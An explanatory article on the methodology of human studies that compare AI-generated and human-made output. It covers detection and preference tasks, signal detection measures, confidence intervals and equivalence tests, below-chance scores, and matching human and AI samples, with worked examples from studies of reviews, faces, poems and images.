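# Designing valid human studies that compare AI output with human output

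## What studies comparing AI and human output measure

To find out how close AI systems have come to human work, researchers often ask people to judge samples of both. They collect texts, images, recordings or pieces of professional work, some made by people and some by an AI system, and participants say where each one came from or how good it is. The samples are the study's items, and the participants are its judges. Many public claims about AI rest on such studies, for instance the claim that fake product reviews now pass for real ones. How well a study supports such a claim depends on what the researchers asked the judges and how they designed the test.

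The idea of using a human judge to answer a question about machines goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which Turing thought too loose to answer, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Typing keeps tone of voice from affecting the judgement. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. The baseline was the interrogator's error rate when both players were human, which need not be the 50% expected from guessing.

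In most current studies, judges no longer hold a conversation with whoever produced the output. They see only a finished item, such as a review, photograph or report. Every judge can therefore see the same items, which makes results easier to compare and repeat, but judges cannot ask follow-up questions to get evidence that the item lacks.

### Three questions and the target claim

Studies with human judges address three questions that are easy to confuse: whether people can tell AI output from human output (detection), which they rate higher or choose (preference), and how the output affects what they believe, buy or share (effect).

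Different measures can give different results for the same output. A reader may recognise an AI text at once and still like it better. A fake review that any careful reader would detect might still raise sales, because few shoppers read carefully. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which people often saw generated faces as more trustworthy than real ones. That finding is about impressions, so it can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

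The target claim is the statement about the world that researchers want their study to support. To be testable, it has to specify the use of AI, the people and the setting. "The model writes product reviews like a person" specifies none of these, so it could mean any of the following.

| Possible meaning | What a study would have to measure |
|---|---|
| Readers on the lookout for AI reviews cannot pick them out | Real-or-fake judgements from people who know that some reviews are AI-made |
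| Ordinary shoppers do not become suspicious | Whether shoppers who have had no warning raise the possibility themselves |
| Readers find the model's reviews as useful as buyers' reviews | Ratings or choices from readers who do not know the source |
| The model's reviews sell products as well as buyers' reviews do | Purchases after people have read one kind or the other |
| A fraudster with no special skill could produce convincing reviews | Any of the above, with reviews from a simple request to the model |

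*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that bears on the first of these meanings. The researchers showed 288 UK adults 50 reviews, one at a time. Half came from Amazon's home and kitchen section, and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 model had written the other half. Based on an analysis of several thousand real reviews, the researchers had instructed the model to vary the length, keep the tone casual and include some misspellings. The instructions asked participants, who knew the purpose of the study, to imagine working in Amazon's quality assurance department and to mark each review as real or fake. They were right 50.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

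People who are bad at spotting fake reviews when they are looking for them are unlikely to do much better when they are not, so the result partly supports the claim about ordinary shoppers. It doesn't support the claim about sales, because none of the paper's three studies measured persuasion, despite the "persuaders" in its title. One tested people, another gave the same reviews to seven AI models, and the third compared the cues that people and models relied on. The authors conclude that review systems without trustworthy purchase verification are now open to mechanised fraud. That argument depends partly on the detection score, but it also requires that fake reviews change what people buy, for which the authors rely on earlier research, and that platforms have no other good way to catch the fakes. The studies leave open whether an unskilled fraudster could produce equally convincing reviews,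 because the model was given elaborate instructions.

### Tasks and labels

Meng and colleagues used a single-item task, in which the judge sees one item and calls it human or AI. In a paired task, the judge sees a human item and an AI item together and says which is which. Turing's game is a paired task, since the interrogator knows that one player is a human and the other is a machine.

The single-item and paired tasks suit different target claims. The single-item task is closer to most everyday situations, because a photograph in a news feed or a review under a product usually appears without a human-made counterpart beside it. But some people suspect AI more readily than others, and this affects their single-item scores whatever their skill. In a paired task, the judge must pick exactly one item every time, so a general readiness to suspect AI cannot affect the score. Judges may still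 favour the left or right side of the screen, so researchers randomise the items' positions.

Psychologists usually call the single-item task "yes/no" and the paired task "two-alternative forced choice", but usage varies, so it is safer to check what participants were shown than to rely on the name. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) ran both tasks in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* and called the single-item one the "forced-choice task".

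Studies also differ in what judges know about the source. Judges are told who or what made each item in a labelled condition but not in a blind one. A detection test has to be blind because a label would give away the answer. A preference test can use either condition, and comparing blind with labelled ratings separates what people think of the item from what they think of AI. The wording of a label matters too. Kamali and colleagues cite research on misinformation in which the label "potentially misleading" reduced people's stated intention to share a post more than "AI-generated" did.

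Not knowing whether a particular item is AI-made is different from not knowing that AI is involved at all. Participants in the review study did not know which reviews were AI-made, but they knew that some were, whereas a shopper on Amazon may not be thinking about that possibility.

### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

A single-item detection test produces two basic numbers: the hit rate, which is the share of AI items that judges call AI, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of human items that judges call AI. Both are needed to tell whether judges can distinguish AI items from human ones. In the review study, the hit rate was 35.8% and the false-alarm rate was 34.2%, so judges suspected AI reviews hardly more often than human reviews. The hit rate alone would have made the judges seem gullible.

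Papers do not always report hit rates and false-alarm rates under those names. Meng and colleagues treat real reviews as the class to be found, so their "recall" of 0.658 for real reviews is one minus the false-alarm rate. Gray and colleagues report a hit rate of 41% as "detection accuracy" for super-recognizers, people with exceptional skill at recognising faces. With false alarms taken into account, the group was almost exactly at chance, although 41% alone looks worse than guessing.

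Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, offers a way to combine the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the standard version. Each item gives the judge some evidence, which here can be thought of as how artificial the item feels. AI items produce more evidence on average, but both kinds vary, so their distributions form two overlapping bell curves. The judge calls an item AI when the evidence exceeds a cut-off, known as the criterion. Lowering the criterion makes the judge correctly identify more AI items (hits) but also mislabel more human items as AI (false alarms). Hits can rise while false alarms fall only if the curves are further apart.

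Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in units of their standard deviation (the usual measure of spread):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell the two kinds of item apart. The usual measure of the criterion, c, is the average of the same two z values with the sign reversed. It is zero for a judge who leans neither way and positive for one who needs a lot of evidence before calling something AI. The overall rates from the review study give a d′ of about 0.04 and a c of about 0.39, which means that the judges had almost no sensitivity and leaned clearly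 towards "real".

Percent correct combines how well people can tell items apart with how readily they say "yes". *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) compares two imaginary participants in a memory test. One has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, and gets 84% of answers right. The other says "yes" far more readily, with rates of 98% and 50%, and gets 74% right. Both have a d′ of about 2, which means their memory is about equally good, so the ten-point gap comes from how readily they say "yes".

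The hit rate can rise without people getting better at telling AI faces from real ones. Gray and colleagues gave some participants a lesson of about five minutes, with practice and feedback, on the faults that reveal generated faces. Among people of ordinary ability, the hit rate was 31% in an untrained group and 51% in a trained one, but the trained group's d′ was −0.07, not significantly different from zero. The lesson had removed a bias towards answering "real", and the trained participants now called roughly half the faces AI, whether the faces were generated or real.

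Sensitivity did improve, from a d′ of −0.49. A negative value means that judges called photographs AI more often than they called generated faces AI. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute negative values to chance variation or to participants mixing up the response buttons. Gray and colleagues' explanation is that generated faces now look more real to people than real ones do. If so, the untrained judges were responding to an actual difference between the two sets of faces but drawing the wrong conclusion about which set was generated.

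### One ability, two scores

In the experiment by Kamali and colleagues, participants correctly identified 76% of AI images and 74% of real photographs, so they mistook 26% of the photographs for AI images. Treating these overall rates as one judge's keeps the arithmetic simple, though a d′ calculated from pooled rates is not exactly the average of the individual d′ values.

z(0.76) = 0.71 and z(0.26) = −0.64

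d′ = 0.71 − (−0.64) = 1.35

In a single-item task with equal numbers of photographs and AI images, this judge correctly identifies 76% of one type and 74% of the other, for an overall accuracy of 75%.

Now give the same judge the images in pairs. The judge compares two feelings of artificiality and picks the image with the stronger one. On average the AI image is ahead by d′. Both feelings vary, however, and the difference between two independent quantities varies more than either of them does: its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41, times as large. The judge is right whenever the difference comes out in favour of the AI image, and the probability of that is

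Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(1.35/1.41) = Φ(0.95) ≈ 83%

where Φ reverses z, turning a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. For a judge with a neutral criterion, the matching formula for the single-item task is Φ(d′/2), which gives 75%.

The same ability therefore produces different accuracy scores in the two tasks. Judges who score 75% on single images would be expected to score 83% on pairs, so a reader comparing one study of each kind might wrongly conclude that the second team's judges were more skilled or its AI images cruder. The gap shrinks as sensitivity falls. The judges of the product reviews would be expected to score about 51% on both tasks.

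The conversion gives a prediction, which can be wrong. In the face experiments, trained super-recognizers had a d′ of 0.74 with single faces, which predicts about 70% correct with pairs. A separate group of trained super-recognizers scored 64% with pairs. Part of the gap may come from differences between the groups, or from the pairs, which the researchers matched for apparent gender and ethnicity. A hearing study, *Object-based attention modulates the discrimination of level increments in stop-consonant noise bursts*, found no significant difference between converted and observed results. It also found none without the conversion, so it was a weak test of the conversion.

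The conversion assumes that both curves are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide. If they are not, d′ depends on the criterion as well as on ability. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal width particularly doubtful and note that it cannot be tested with yes-or-no answers alone. Confidence ratings are worth collecting because they make that test possible. The calculation also fails when a judge catches every AI item, because z is infinite for a hit rate of 100%. This happens easily when each judge sees only a few items, and the usual remedy is to adjust the counts slightly before calculating d′.

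### Four design choices

Even a correctly calculated d′ describes only the items and judges in the study. Four choices by the researchers can change the result while the AI system stays the same. Matching is the choice of which human items to compare with the AI items, and it determines whether differences in subject, length or the makers' skill could reveal which items are AI-made. Selection is the choice between using the AI items as generated and using only the best from a larger number. The base rate is the share of items that are AI-made. It can affect how readily judges call something AI and, through Bayes' rule, determines how often they are right when they do. Incentives are whatever judges stand to gain from a correct answer, and they affect how hard people look. Participants in the review study had about ten minutes for 50 reviews and no money of their own at stake.

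## Laboratory detection tests and the meaning of near-chance scores

Judges in laboratory detection tests now often score close to 50%. The usual summary, that people cannot tell AI output from human output, is one possible explanation. Another is that the judges have some ability to tell them apart, but the study was too small to show it. A score below 50% can come from judges who notice a real difference but link it to the wrong source.

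### Recent scores

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people judged text, images or voices. Seventeen studies explicitly cast doubt on whether people do better than chance, six concluded that they do, and seven gave no clear verdict. Ramos also calculated 34 accuracy estimates, each with a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true values that fit the data. Eight intervals lay entirely above 50%, one lay entirely below it, and 25 included it. The eight above 50% were for all three voice estimates, three of the seven image estimates and two of the 24 text estimates. Ramos concludes that people in general do not distinguish AI content from human content "reliably better than chance".

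"Reliably" can mean that the judges' score is unlikely to be luck, or that the judges are accurate enough to depend on. Some of the 17 doubtful verdicts seem to use the second meaning. Barrington, Cooper and Farid called people "poorly equipped" to detect cloned voices, although their estimate is one of the eight above 50%. Fiedler and Döpke found that German university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones, which gives a low but above-zero d′ of about 0.5.

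Scores also depend on which AI system produced the items. Das's *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* (Epoch AI) reports that US adults identify images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, compared with 54% for models released since 2025. If Epoch AI chose both sets of images in the same way, the 17-point fall is good evidence that newer images are harder to spot. Whether 54% is close to chance depends on what the figure counts. If it is the share of AI images that people recognised, it is a hit rate and should be compared with the share of real photographs that the same people called AI.

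Some larger studies find scores further from 50%. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 players of an online quiz. The players were right 62% of the time, and with so many answers, luck cannot explain the 12-point gap from 50%. Their accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6 for a judge with a neutral criterion.

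### Failing to beat chance

One of the studies in Ramos's review, by Jain, asked 20 experienced oral and facial surgeons whether a person or ChatGPT had written research manuscripts. They were right 54% of the time. To see how little a score like this can settle, suppose that it came from 20 independent judgements. The Wilson interval, which Ramos uses, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

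where p is the observed share of correct answers, n is the number of judgements and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.54 and n = 20, the result is roughly 33% to 73%.

The data are therefore consistent with surgeons being right anywhere from one time in three to nearly three times in four. An ordinary significance test checks only whether 50% is in that range. It is, so the test does not reject chance, but the same data do not reject 70% either.

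Small studies usually miss even a moderate ability. Judges who give 20 answers must get at least 15 right to score significantly above chance on a standard two-sided test. Judges whose true accuracy is 60% will do so only about 13% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 54%, a study needs about 1,200 independent judgements.

The same score can mean something different in a larger study. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) also reports 54% accuracy, from 165 users of a website that showed images in sequences of 20. If each user completed one sequence, there were 3,300 judgements, and treating them as independent gives an interval of about 52% to 56%. Despite the title, this suggests a slight ability to identify AI-generated images, even in a deliberately difficult set. The true interval is somewhat wider, because answers from the same person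 or about the same image tend to be similar.

### Testing for equivalence

To claim that judges are no better than chance, researchers need a test that can support that conclusion, such as an equivalence test. No study can show that accuracy is exactly 50%, so the researchers first choose a margin, a range around 50% within which any ability would be too small to matter for the target claim.

Suppose they choose 45% to 55%. They then run two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that true accuracy is 45% or lower and the other against the hypothesis that it is 55% or higher. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the researchers can conclude that accuracy lies within the margin. In practice, they can simply check whether the 90% confidence interval fits inside it. (The interval is 90% because each test allows a 5% error at one end.)

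If judges get 54% correct over 20 judgements, the 90% interval runs from about 36% to 71%. That is too wide to establish whether they can tell the difference.

The review study by Meng and colleagues gives a much more precise estimate. Its score of 50.8% comes from 14,400 answers, so the 90% interval is about 50.1% to 51.5% if the answers are independent. Even if participants' scores varied twice as much as expected from luck alone, the interval would be only about 49% to 52%. This is good evidence that people like these participants had practically no ability to tell which of those 50 reviews were AI-written.

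A narrower equivalence margin requires a larger study. If true accuracy is exactly 50%, a study needs about 860 independent judgements for an 80% chance of showing that accuracy is within five points of 50%. For a margin of two points, it needs about 5,400.

Researchers should fix the margin before they see the data, because anyone who sets it afterwards can make it wide enough to contain the result. The target claim should determine its width. Five points may be reasonable for a claim about individual readers. A judge with a neutral criterion who is right 55% of the time calls 55% of AI items AI, but also 45% of human items, which is too inaccurate for moderating a website.

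The same margin would be too wide for a claim about crowds. If 101 judges are each right 55% of the time and err independently, a majority vote will be right about 84% of the time. Real crowds gain less because the same items fool many people. Gray and colleagues cite one study in which combining people's answers improved the detection of generated faces and another in which it gave ordinary observers no advantage.

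### Scores below chance

Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, of the University of Pittsburgh, predicted that people would score at chance when judging whether poems were written by a person or an AI system, and registered that prediction before collecting data. They took five poems by each of ten well-known English-language poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky. For each poet, they asked ChatGPT 3.5 to "write a short poem in the style of" that poet and kept the first five results, without selecting among outputs or giving further instructions. Each of 1,634 participants then read ten poems in random order, five by one poet and five AI imitations of that poet, and said whether a person or an AI system had written each one.

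Participants were right 46.6% of the time. With 16,340 answers, the 95% interval is about 45.8% to 47.4% if the answers are independent, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation for a score below 50%. The result also held in a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual poems. The odds of participants attributing a poem to a human were about a quarter lower for the human poems than for the AI imitations. The five poems that participants least often attributed to a human were all by human poets.

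Judges who cannot tell two sets of poems apart would not consistently score below 50%. These readers must have responded to some difference between the sets, and Porter and Machery conclude that they shared mistaken rules of thumb. One of these rules may have been about rhyme. Every line rhymed in 89% of the AI poems but in only 40% of the human ones, and readers showed some tendency to attribute fully rhymed poems to people, although the evidence for this fell short of the threshold the researchers had set.

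In a second experiment with 696 new participants, readers rated the AI poems higher for overall quality, but they rated any poem lower when told that AI had written it. Porter and Machery think the broader explanation is that readers found the AI poems easier to understand and liked them better, but expected AI poetry to be worse, and so took their enjoyment as a sign of a human author.

The error was consistent but small. A score of 46.6% corresponds to a d′ of about −0.17, and participants agreed with one another barely more than they would have by guessing. Their score was significantly below chance, but it would still count as equivalent to chance under an equivalence test with a margin of five percentage points. The results are compatible because an effect can differ from zero and still be smaller than the margin.

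The reversal was larger for faces. In Gray and colleagues' single-item task, the two untrained groups of ordinary ability had average d′ values of −0.49 and −0.47. The reversal also appeared in the paired task, where two new groups of ordinary ability, 65 people from the recruitment site Prolific and 54 from a database of research volunteers, each picked out the generated face only 42% of the time. A bias towards answering "real" therefore cannot explain the reversal.

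Gray and colleagues cite an explanation based on how face generators work. StyleGAN3, the generator they used, tends to produce faces near the average of the photographs it learned from. Average faces seem more familiar, and people take familiarity as a sign that a face is real.

Scores reliably below 50% count against the claim that AI faces are indistinguishable from real ones, because people are responding to a difference between them. But these scores support the claim that a fraudster could pass off a generated face as real more strongly than a score of 50% would. Researchers should therefore test for scores both above and below 50%. If they test only for above-chance scores, they will get the same negative result for people who guess and people who are consistently wrong.

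A low score on the AI items alone does not show a reversal. Ramos's table lists a study by Alkhofi in which university instructors had a 28% chance of correctly identifying machine translations, "significantly below the 50% expected". If that figure covers only the machine translations, the instructors may have been reluctant to label any translation machine-made. They would be below chance only if they labelled more than 28% of the human translations machine-made.

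### How Ramos calculated the intervals

Ramos's count of eight estimates above 50% and one below depends on how wide the intervals are. Most of the studies gave only the total share of correct answers, not scores for individual judges, so Ramos used the number of judges as the sample size. The formula therefore assumes one right-or-wrong answer per judge. Most judges gave several, and an average over many answers varies much less than a single answer.

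Gray and colleagues report how widely individual scores varied, so their results show how much this can matter. The standard error of the group's average is the standard deviation of those scores divided by the square root of the number of judges. For untrained participants in the paired task, the table compares intervals calculated this way with those Ramos's method would give.

| Group | Average accuracy | 95% interval from individual scores | 95% interval by Ramos's method |
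|---|---|---|---|
| 69 super-recognizers | 54% | 49% to 59% | 42% to 65% |
| 65 Prolific participants | 42% | 38% to 46% | 31% to 54% |
| 54 database volunteers | 42% | 39% to 45% | 30% to 55% |

Ramos's method would make both groups of ordinary participants seem compatible with guessing, although their own scores show that they were below chance. Some of the 25 intervals in the review that include 50% probably hide similar findings, either above or below chance. Using the total number of answers as the sample size would instead make the intervals too narrow, because it ignores differences between judges. The best remedy is to publish each judge's answer to each item.

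The problem is most obvious in the two studies, out of the 30, that had only two judges. In one, two expert poets both identified the AI-generated poem. In the other, two people who assess applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. By Ramos's method, even a perfect score from two judges has an interval of 34% to 100%, so neither study could have counted as above chance. With perfect scores, a study needs at least four judges for the whole interval to be above 50%.

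Yet a score of 99% is possible only for someone who has judged at least 67 items, so the second study contains strong evidence that its two assessors could recognise those statements. It can't show how other assessors would do. A wide interval is a sensible warning about that, but the formula doesn't take into account how much assessors differ.

Ramos also took the share of correct answers from each study without separating hits from false alarms. One of the eight estimates above chance comes from Högemann, Betke and Thomas, who report that participants identified 63.7% of AI-generated images. People who labelled 63.7% of both the real and the AI-generated images as AI would have scored the same.

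Ramos does not combine the studies into one average, because they ranged from children judging pictures to surgeons judging manuscripts, and warns that the intervals assume judges within a study are much alike. The review supports the conclusion that high scores are uncommon, especially for text, but it does not establish that the judges in the other 25 cases had no ability to tell AI output from human output.

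### Good judges in a poor average

An average of 54% could come from a group in which everyone has a slight ability. It could also come from a group in which nine people in ten guess and the tenth is right 90% of the time:

0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90% = 54%

The two groups are much the same for a claim about what ordinary readers will notice, but very different for a claim that nobody can detect the output. A newspaper or a bank could find the good judges in the second group and rely on them.

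The untrained super-recognizers in Gray and colleagues' single-item task had an average d′ of 0.02, which is close to chance, but their scores varied more than luck alone would explain. The standard deviation was 0.63, whereas guessing on the 160 faces each person judged would have produced only about 0.2. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one super-recognizer in six had a d′ above 0.65, enough to get about 63% of single faces right. About as many scored equally far below zero, which offset the high scores in the average. Those low scores mean that they saw a difference but interpreted it backwards.

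Picking the top scorers from one short session is a poor way to find good judges. If 165 people guess their way through 20 images each, three or four of them should get at least 15 right. Researchers therefore need to retest the top scorers on new items, or choose judges in advance by another measure, as Gray and colleagues did with face recognition tests. A study of 250 people by Chow, McGugin and Gauthier, included in Ramos's review, found that some people are consistently better than others at telling real faces from generated ones, and that general skill at recognising objects predicted this ability.

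### Viewing time, training and feedback

Scores also depend on how long judges look and what they have learned beforehand. Kamali and colleagues randomly varied how long each image stayed on the screen. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025), people did better the longer they looked. A score from brief viewing is therefore a poor guide to how well people detect fakes when they look carefully, though it may be a fair guide to what they notice while scrolling.

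The random assignment matters because people who choose to look longer may differ in other ways. In Gray and colleagues' single-item task, untrained Prolific participants typically answered in about 1.6 seconds and the database volunteers in about 2.3 seconds, yet both groups did equally badly. Within most of the groups, slower people did no better than faster ones.

Training can raise scores too, but small studies of training, like small detection tests, can miss a real effect. Gray and colleagues describe an experiment by Bray and colleagues in which three trained groups scored around 60% on generated faces and an untrained group scored 51%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A gap of about nine points might still be real and useful, so the result does not show that training failed.

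What the training teaches also matters. Gray and colleagues' lesson on visible faults, with feedback on practice faces, was also associated with higher scores in the paired task. Trained super-recognizers scored 64%, ten percentage points higher than untrained ones. Trained Prolific participants scored 48%, six points higher than their untrained counterparts but not significantly different from chance. Trained participants also took much longer over each answer. The design cannot separate the effects of the examples, the feedback and the extra time. Retaking the test seems to help little, since *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* found only a small gain from repeated attempts.

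Macdonald (2026) reports in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* that researchers at the Australian National University instead taught people to look for overall qualities. Generated faces tend to be more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real ones, and less expressive, distinctive and memorable. Several of these qualities are close to the ones that seem to make generated faces pass for real, so the training may work by teaching people to treat the same impression as a sign that a face is generated.

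Macdonald writes that participants' ability to spot AI faces almost doubled after a lesson. Overall accuracy cannot almost double from 50% unless people end up nearly perfect, so probably either participants started well below chance or the figure is a hit rate. A higher hit rate could simply mean that the lesson made people more suspicious of every face.

A fair test of training therefore has to include enough human items to measure false alarms. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* describes a test with 47 real photographs and 50 AI images, which analysts judged before and after a 30-minute lesson from an expert. The lesson used 50 AI images and only seven real ones, which could easily encourage people to answer "AI" more often. Because the test was split almost evenly, the researchers could check whether the analysts had become better at telling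 real photographs from AI images or had only become more likely to answer "AI".

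## Matching human and AI samples, and using enough of them

Even a test with many human items can mislead if the human items differ from the AI items in ways unrelated to who made them. For example, if all the human reviews are about kitchenware and all the AI reviews are about hotels, judges who guess which subject goes with which source can sort the reviews without reading them closely. Researchers try to prevent this by matching the two sets so that origin is the only systematic difference. They also need enough items, because a few items from each source can differ by chance.

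### Differences other than origin

The table sets out the likely effects of eight such differences. It assumes that judges link each cue to the right source.

| Difference | Effect on detection | Effect on preference |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Easier if the subject gives away the source | Favours the side with more appealing subjects |
| Length | Easier if one side is consistently longer; harder if all items are very short | Favours longer items if judges value detail, shorter ones if they dislike padding |
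| Format | Easier if headings, bullet points or typing errors appear mainly on one side | Usually favours the tidier side |
| Image resolution | Easier if only one side looks blurred; harder if blur hides faults on both | Favours the sharper side |
| Genre | Easier in genres that the AI system imitates badly | Favours the side with the more popular genre |
| Date | Easier if older human items show their age; harder if recent "human" items contain AI text | Favours the side that seems current; hidden AI text narrows any gap |
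| Makers' skill | Easier if the human makers are much better or worse than the AI system | Favours AI if the human makers are weak |
| Earlier exposure | Easier, because a judge who knows a poem knows that a person wrote it | Probably favours the familiar item |

Format and genre both mattered in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 students and researchers who specialise in language technology. They identified the source of texts in nine languages with 87.6% accuracy on average, far above most scores for text. One cue was that AI texts often had bullet points and other formatting, while human texts were usually plain blocks. Wang and colleagues note that the plain blocks may result from how the human texts were collected and converted. If so, part of the judges' accuracy came from how the texts were prepared rather than how they were written.

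Accuracy also varied by genre. In paired tasks with Vietnamese text, it was 80% for news but only 51% for Wikipedia articles, perhaps because models learn from so much Wikipedia text. For paintings, *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) cites an experiment in which people correctly identified 69% of portraits as human-made or AI-made, but only 53% of landscapes.

Who produced the human samples can determine the result of a preference test. Wang and colleagues took some of their human texts from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. On emotional questions, three of four judges preferred the AI answers, partly because some Zhihu users were mean-spirited. This result supports the claim that AI answers can be kinder than those on a public forum, but it can't show that they are kinder than a friend's or a counsellor's.

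### How the image pool sets the score

Microsoft's online quiz "Real or Not", which Roca and colleagues analysed, shows how much a headline score depends on the pool of items. The score was 62%, from a pool of about 350 real images and 700 made by diffusion models, the type behind most current image generators. The pool also included faces from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type.

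The score varied with the subject of the image. According to Windows Central's *Only slightly better than a coin flip*, players were right about 65% of the time for images of people and 59% for images of nature. The generator mattered more. Players recognised only 45% of the GAN images, compared with 63% of all AI images. If the quiz had used GAN faces for all its AI images, the same players' hit rate would have fallen by about 18 percentage points.

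Images of people were the easiest overall, but GAN faces were among the hardest AI images. Roca and colleagues suggest that style helps explain this. GANs were trained on photographs that look amateur, whereas most diffusion models produce a polished studio look that the public associates with AI. Real photographs with that look also fooled people. The only three images that fewer than 20% of players judged correctly were real photographs from the US national archives. The hardest, with 12.6% correct, showed American troops in Afghanistan beside a helicopter whose blades seemed frozen. Including more photographs like these would have raised the quiz's false-alarm rate.

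The mix of real and AI images also affects how to interpret the 62%. About two-thirds of the images players saw were AI-made, so someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored about 67%, higher than the average player. Roca and colleagues acknowledge that they did not balance the generators and that players' errors do not measure any generator's overall realism. The 62% accurately describes results on that quiz, but it does not clearly apply to any wider population of images.

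Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, defined their image pool much more clearly. They drew 50 photographs at random from FFHQ, a public collection of Flickr photographs in which software had aligned and cropped every face in the same way. For the AI images, they took 50 faces, without any selection, from StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on the same collection. All the images appeared at 720 by 720 pixels. The two sets therefore had similar framing, subjects and picture quality, and each was a random sample from a known source.

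The 280 participants were also right 62% of the time. Here the figure measures how well people like these participants tell FFHQ photographs from typical StyleGAN2 faces, not how well they detect AI images in general.

### Ways to match the samples

The most direct way to match topic, length and genre is to give people and the AI system the same brief and collect new work from both. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes a collection of 65 stories written to one prompt, which asked for an epic fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of a comic novel. The shared prompt controls subject and style very well, but people wrote only five of the stories, and a result might not hold for other tasks. Using many briefs, with several human writers for each, would keep this control and allow a broader conclusion.

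New human work may contain AI text, which makes the human and AI samples more alike and pushes detection accuracy towards chance. For *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), the researchers logged keystrokes and attempts to paste, asked writers whether they had used AI, and excluded stories that appeared without any typing. They also excluded off-topic stories about a dragon and a world without pain, which several supposedly independent writers had submitted. Using human work from before capable chatbots existed avoids the problem, but then the two samples differ in date.

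Researchers can match samples more closely by pairing each human item with an AI counterpart. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, gave each of 70 FFHQ photographs to ChatGPT-4o and to Google's Imagen 3 system. Each system wrote a prompt to recreate the photograph, then generated a portrait from its own prompt. Each participant judged ten real and ten AI portraits one at a time and never saw two versions of the same person, because the second could have revealed whether the first was real.

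Participants can score well even when AI and human samples are closely paired. In Kim and Kim's study, they were right 85% of the time, although the photographs came from the same collection that Bray and colleagues had used and the generators were much newer. Many said that they had relied on texture or a painting-like appearance, which the pairing did not control for. The two studies also recruited different people, so the generators may not explain all of the difference in scores. Within Kim and Kim's study, however, phone users recognised 88% of the Imagen portraits and 80% of the ChatGPT ones, which were made from the same photographs.

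Researchers can also give the human and AI samples a common style. For images, this means using the same crop, file format and display size. Kim and Kim put a small white patch in the bottom right corner of every portrait, real or AI, to hide any telltale marks there. For text, it can mean removing formatting, correcting spelling or having an editor rewrite all the samples to one template, as some researchers have done with research proposals. Using a language model as the editor is risky because it can make the human texts partly AI-written.

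Even when real and AI-generated images are the same size, the size chosen can limit what the results apply to. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) uses human data from a task that showed portraits at up to 450 pixels and disabled zooming. Judges could not inspect fine detail, so their scores apply best to small pictures. *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios* (2020) describes a more informative design, in which 496 people judged images at varying resolutions. Researchers can measure the effect of resolution when they vary it for both real and AI-generated images.

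If the human and AI samples still differ, statistical adjustment may help. Adding length to the model, for example, in effect compares human and AI items of similar length. This works only if the lengths overlap. Similarly, if every AI answer has bullet points and no human answer does, a researcher cannot separate the effect of bullet points from the effect of origin. Adjustment also cannot account for differences that nobody measured. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, warn that comparisons are generally biased when items are not randomly assigned to the two conditions, and nobody can randomly assign an existing poem to a human or AI author.

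After each judgement, researchers can ask whether the judge had seen the item before, then repeat the analysis without the judgements of recognised items. They should ask about AI items too, because people sometimes "recognise" things they have never seen, and the rate for newly made AI items shows how often this happens. Researchers can avoid most real recognition by using unpublished human work. Participants may also remember items from an earlier attempt, and Kim and Kim kept only people who said it was their first.

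### When matching goes too far

Over-matching happens when matching the samples removes part of the difference that the study is meant to measure. If AI reviews are longer and blander than customers' reviews, an editor who shortens and enlivens the AI reviews will make them harder to detect, and the result will describe edited reviews rather than what the AI wrote.

Bray and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment that used real and generated faces with plain backgrounds and left out generated faces with obvious faults. Participants scored 48.2%. Bray and colleagues object that neither set was representative of its source. StyleGAN2 produces some images with odd backgrounds and warped details, so removing them makes the test harder than it would be with typical output. The score is more relevant to a fraudster who discards bad images than to one who uses the first image generated.

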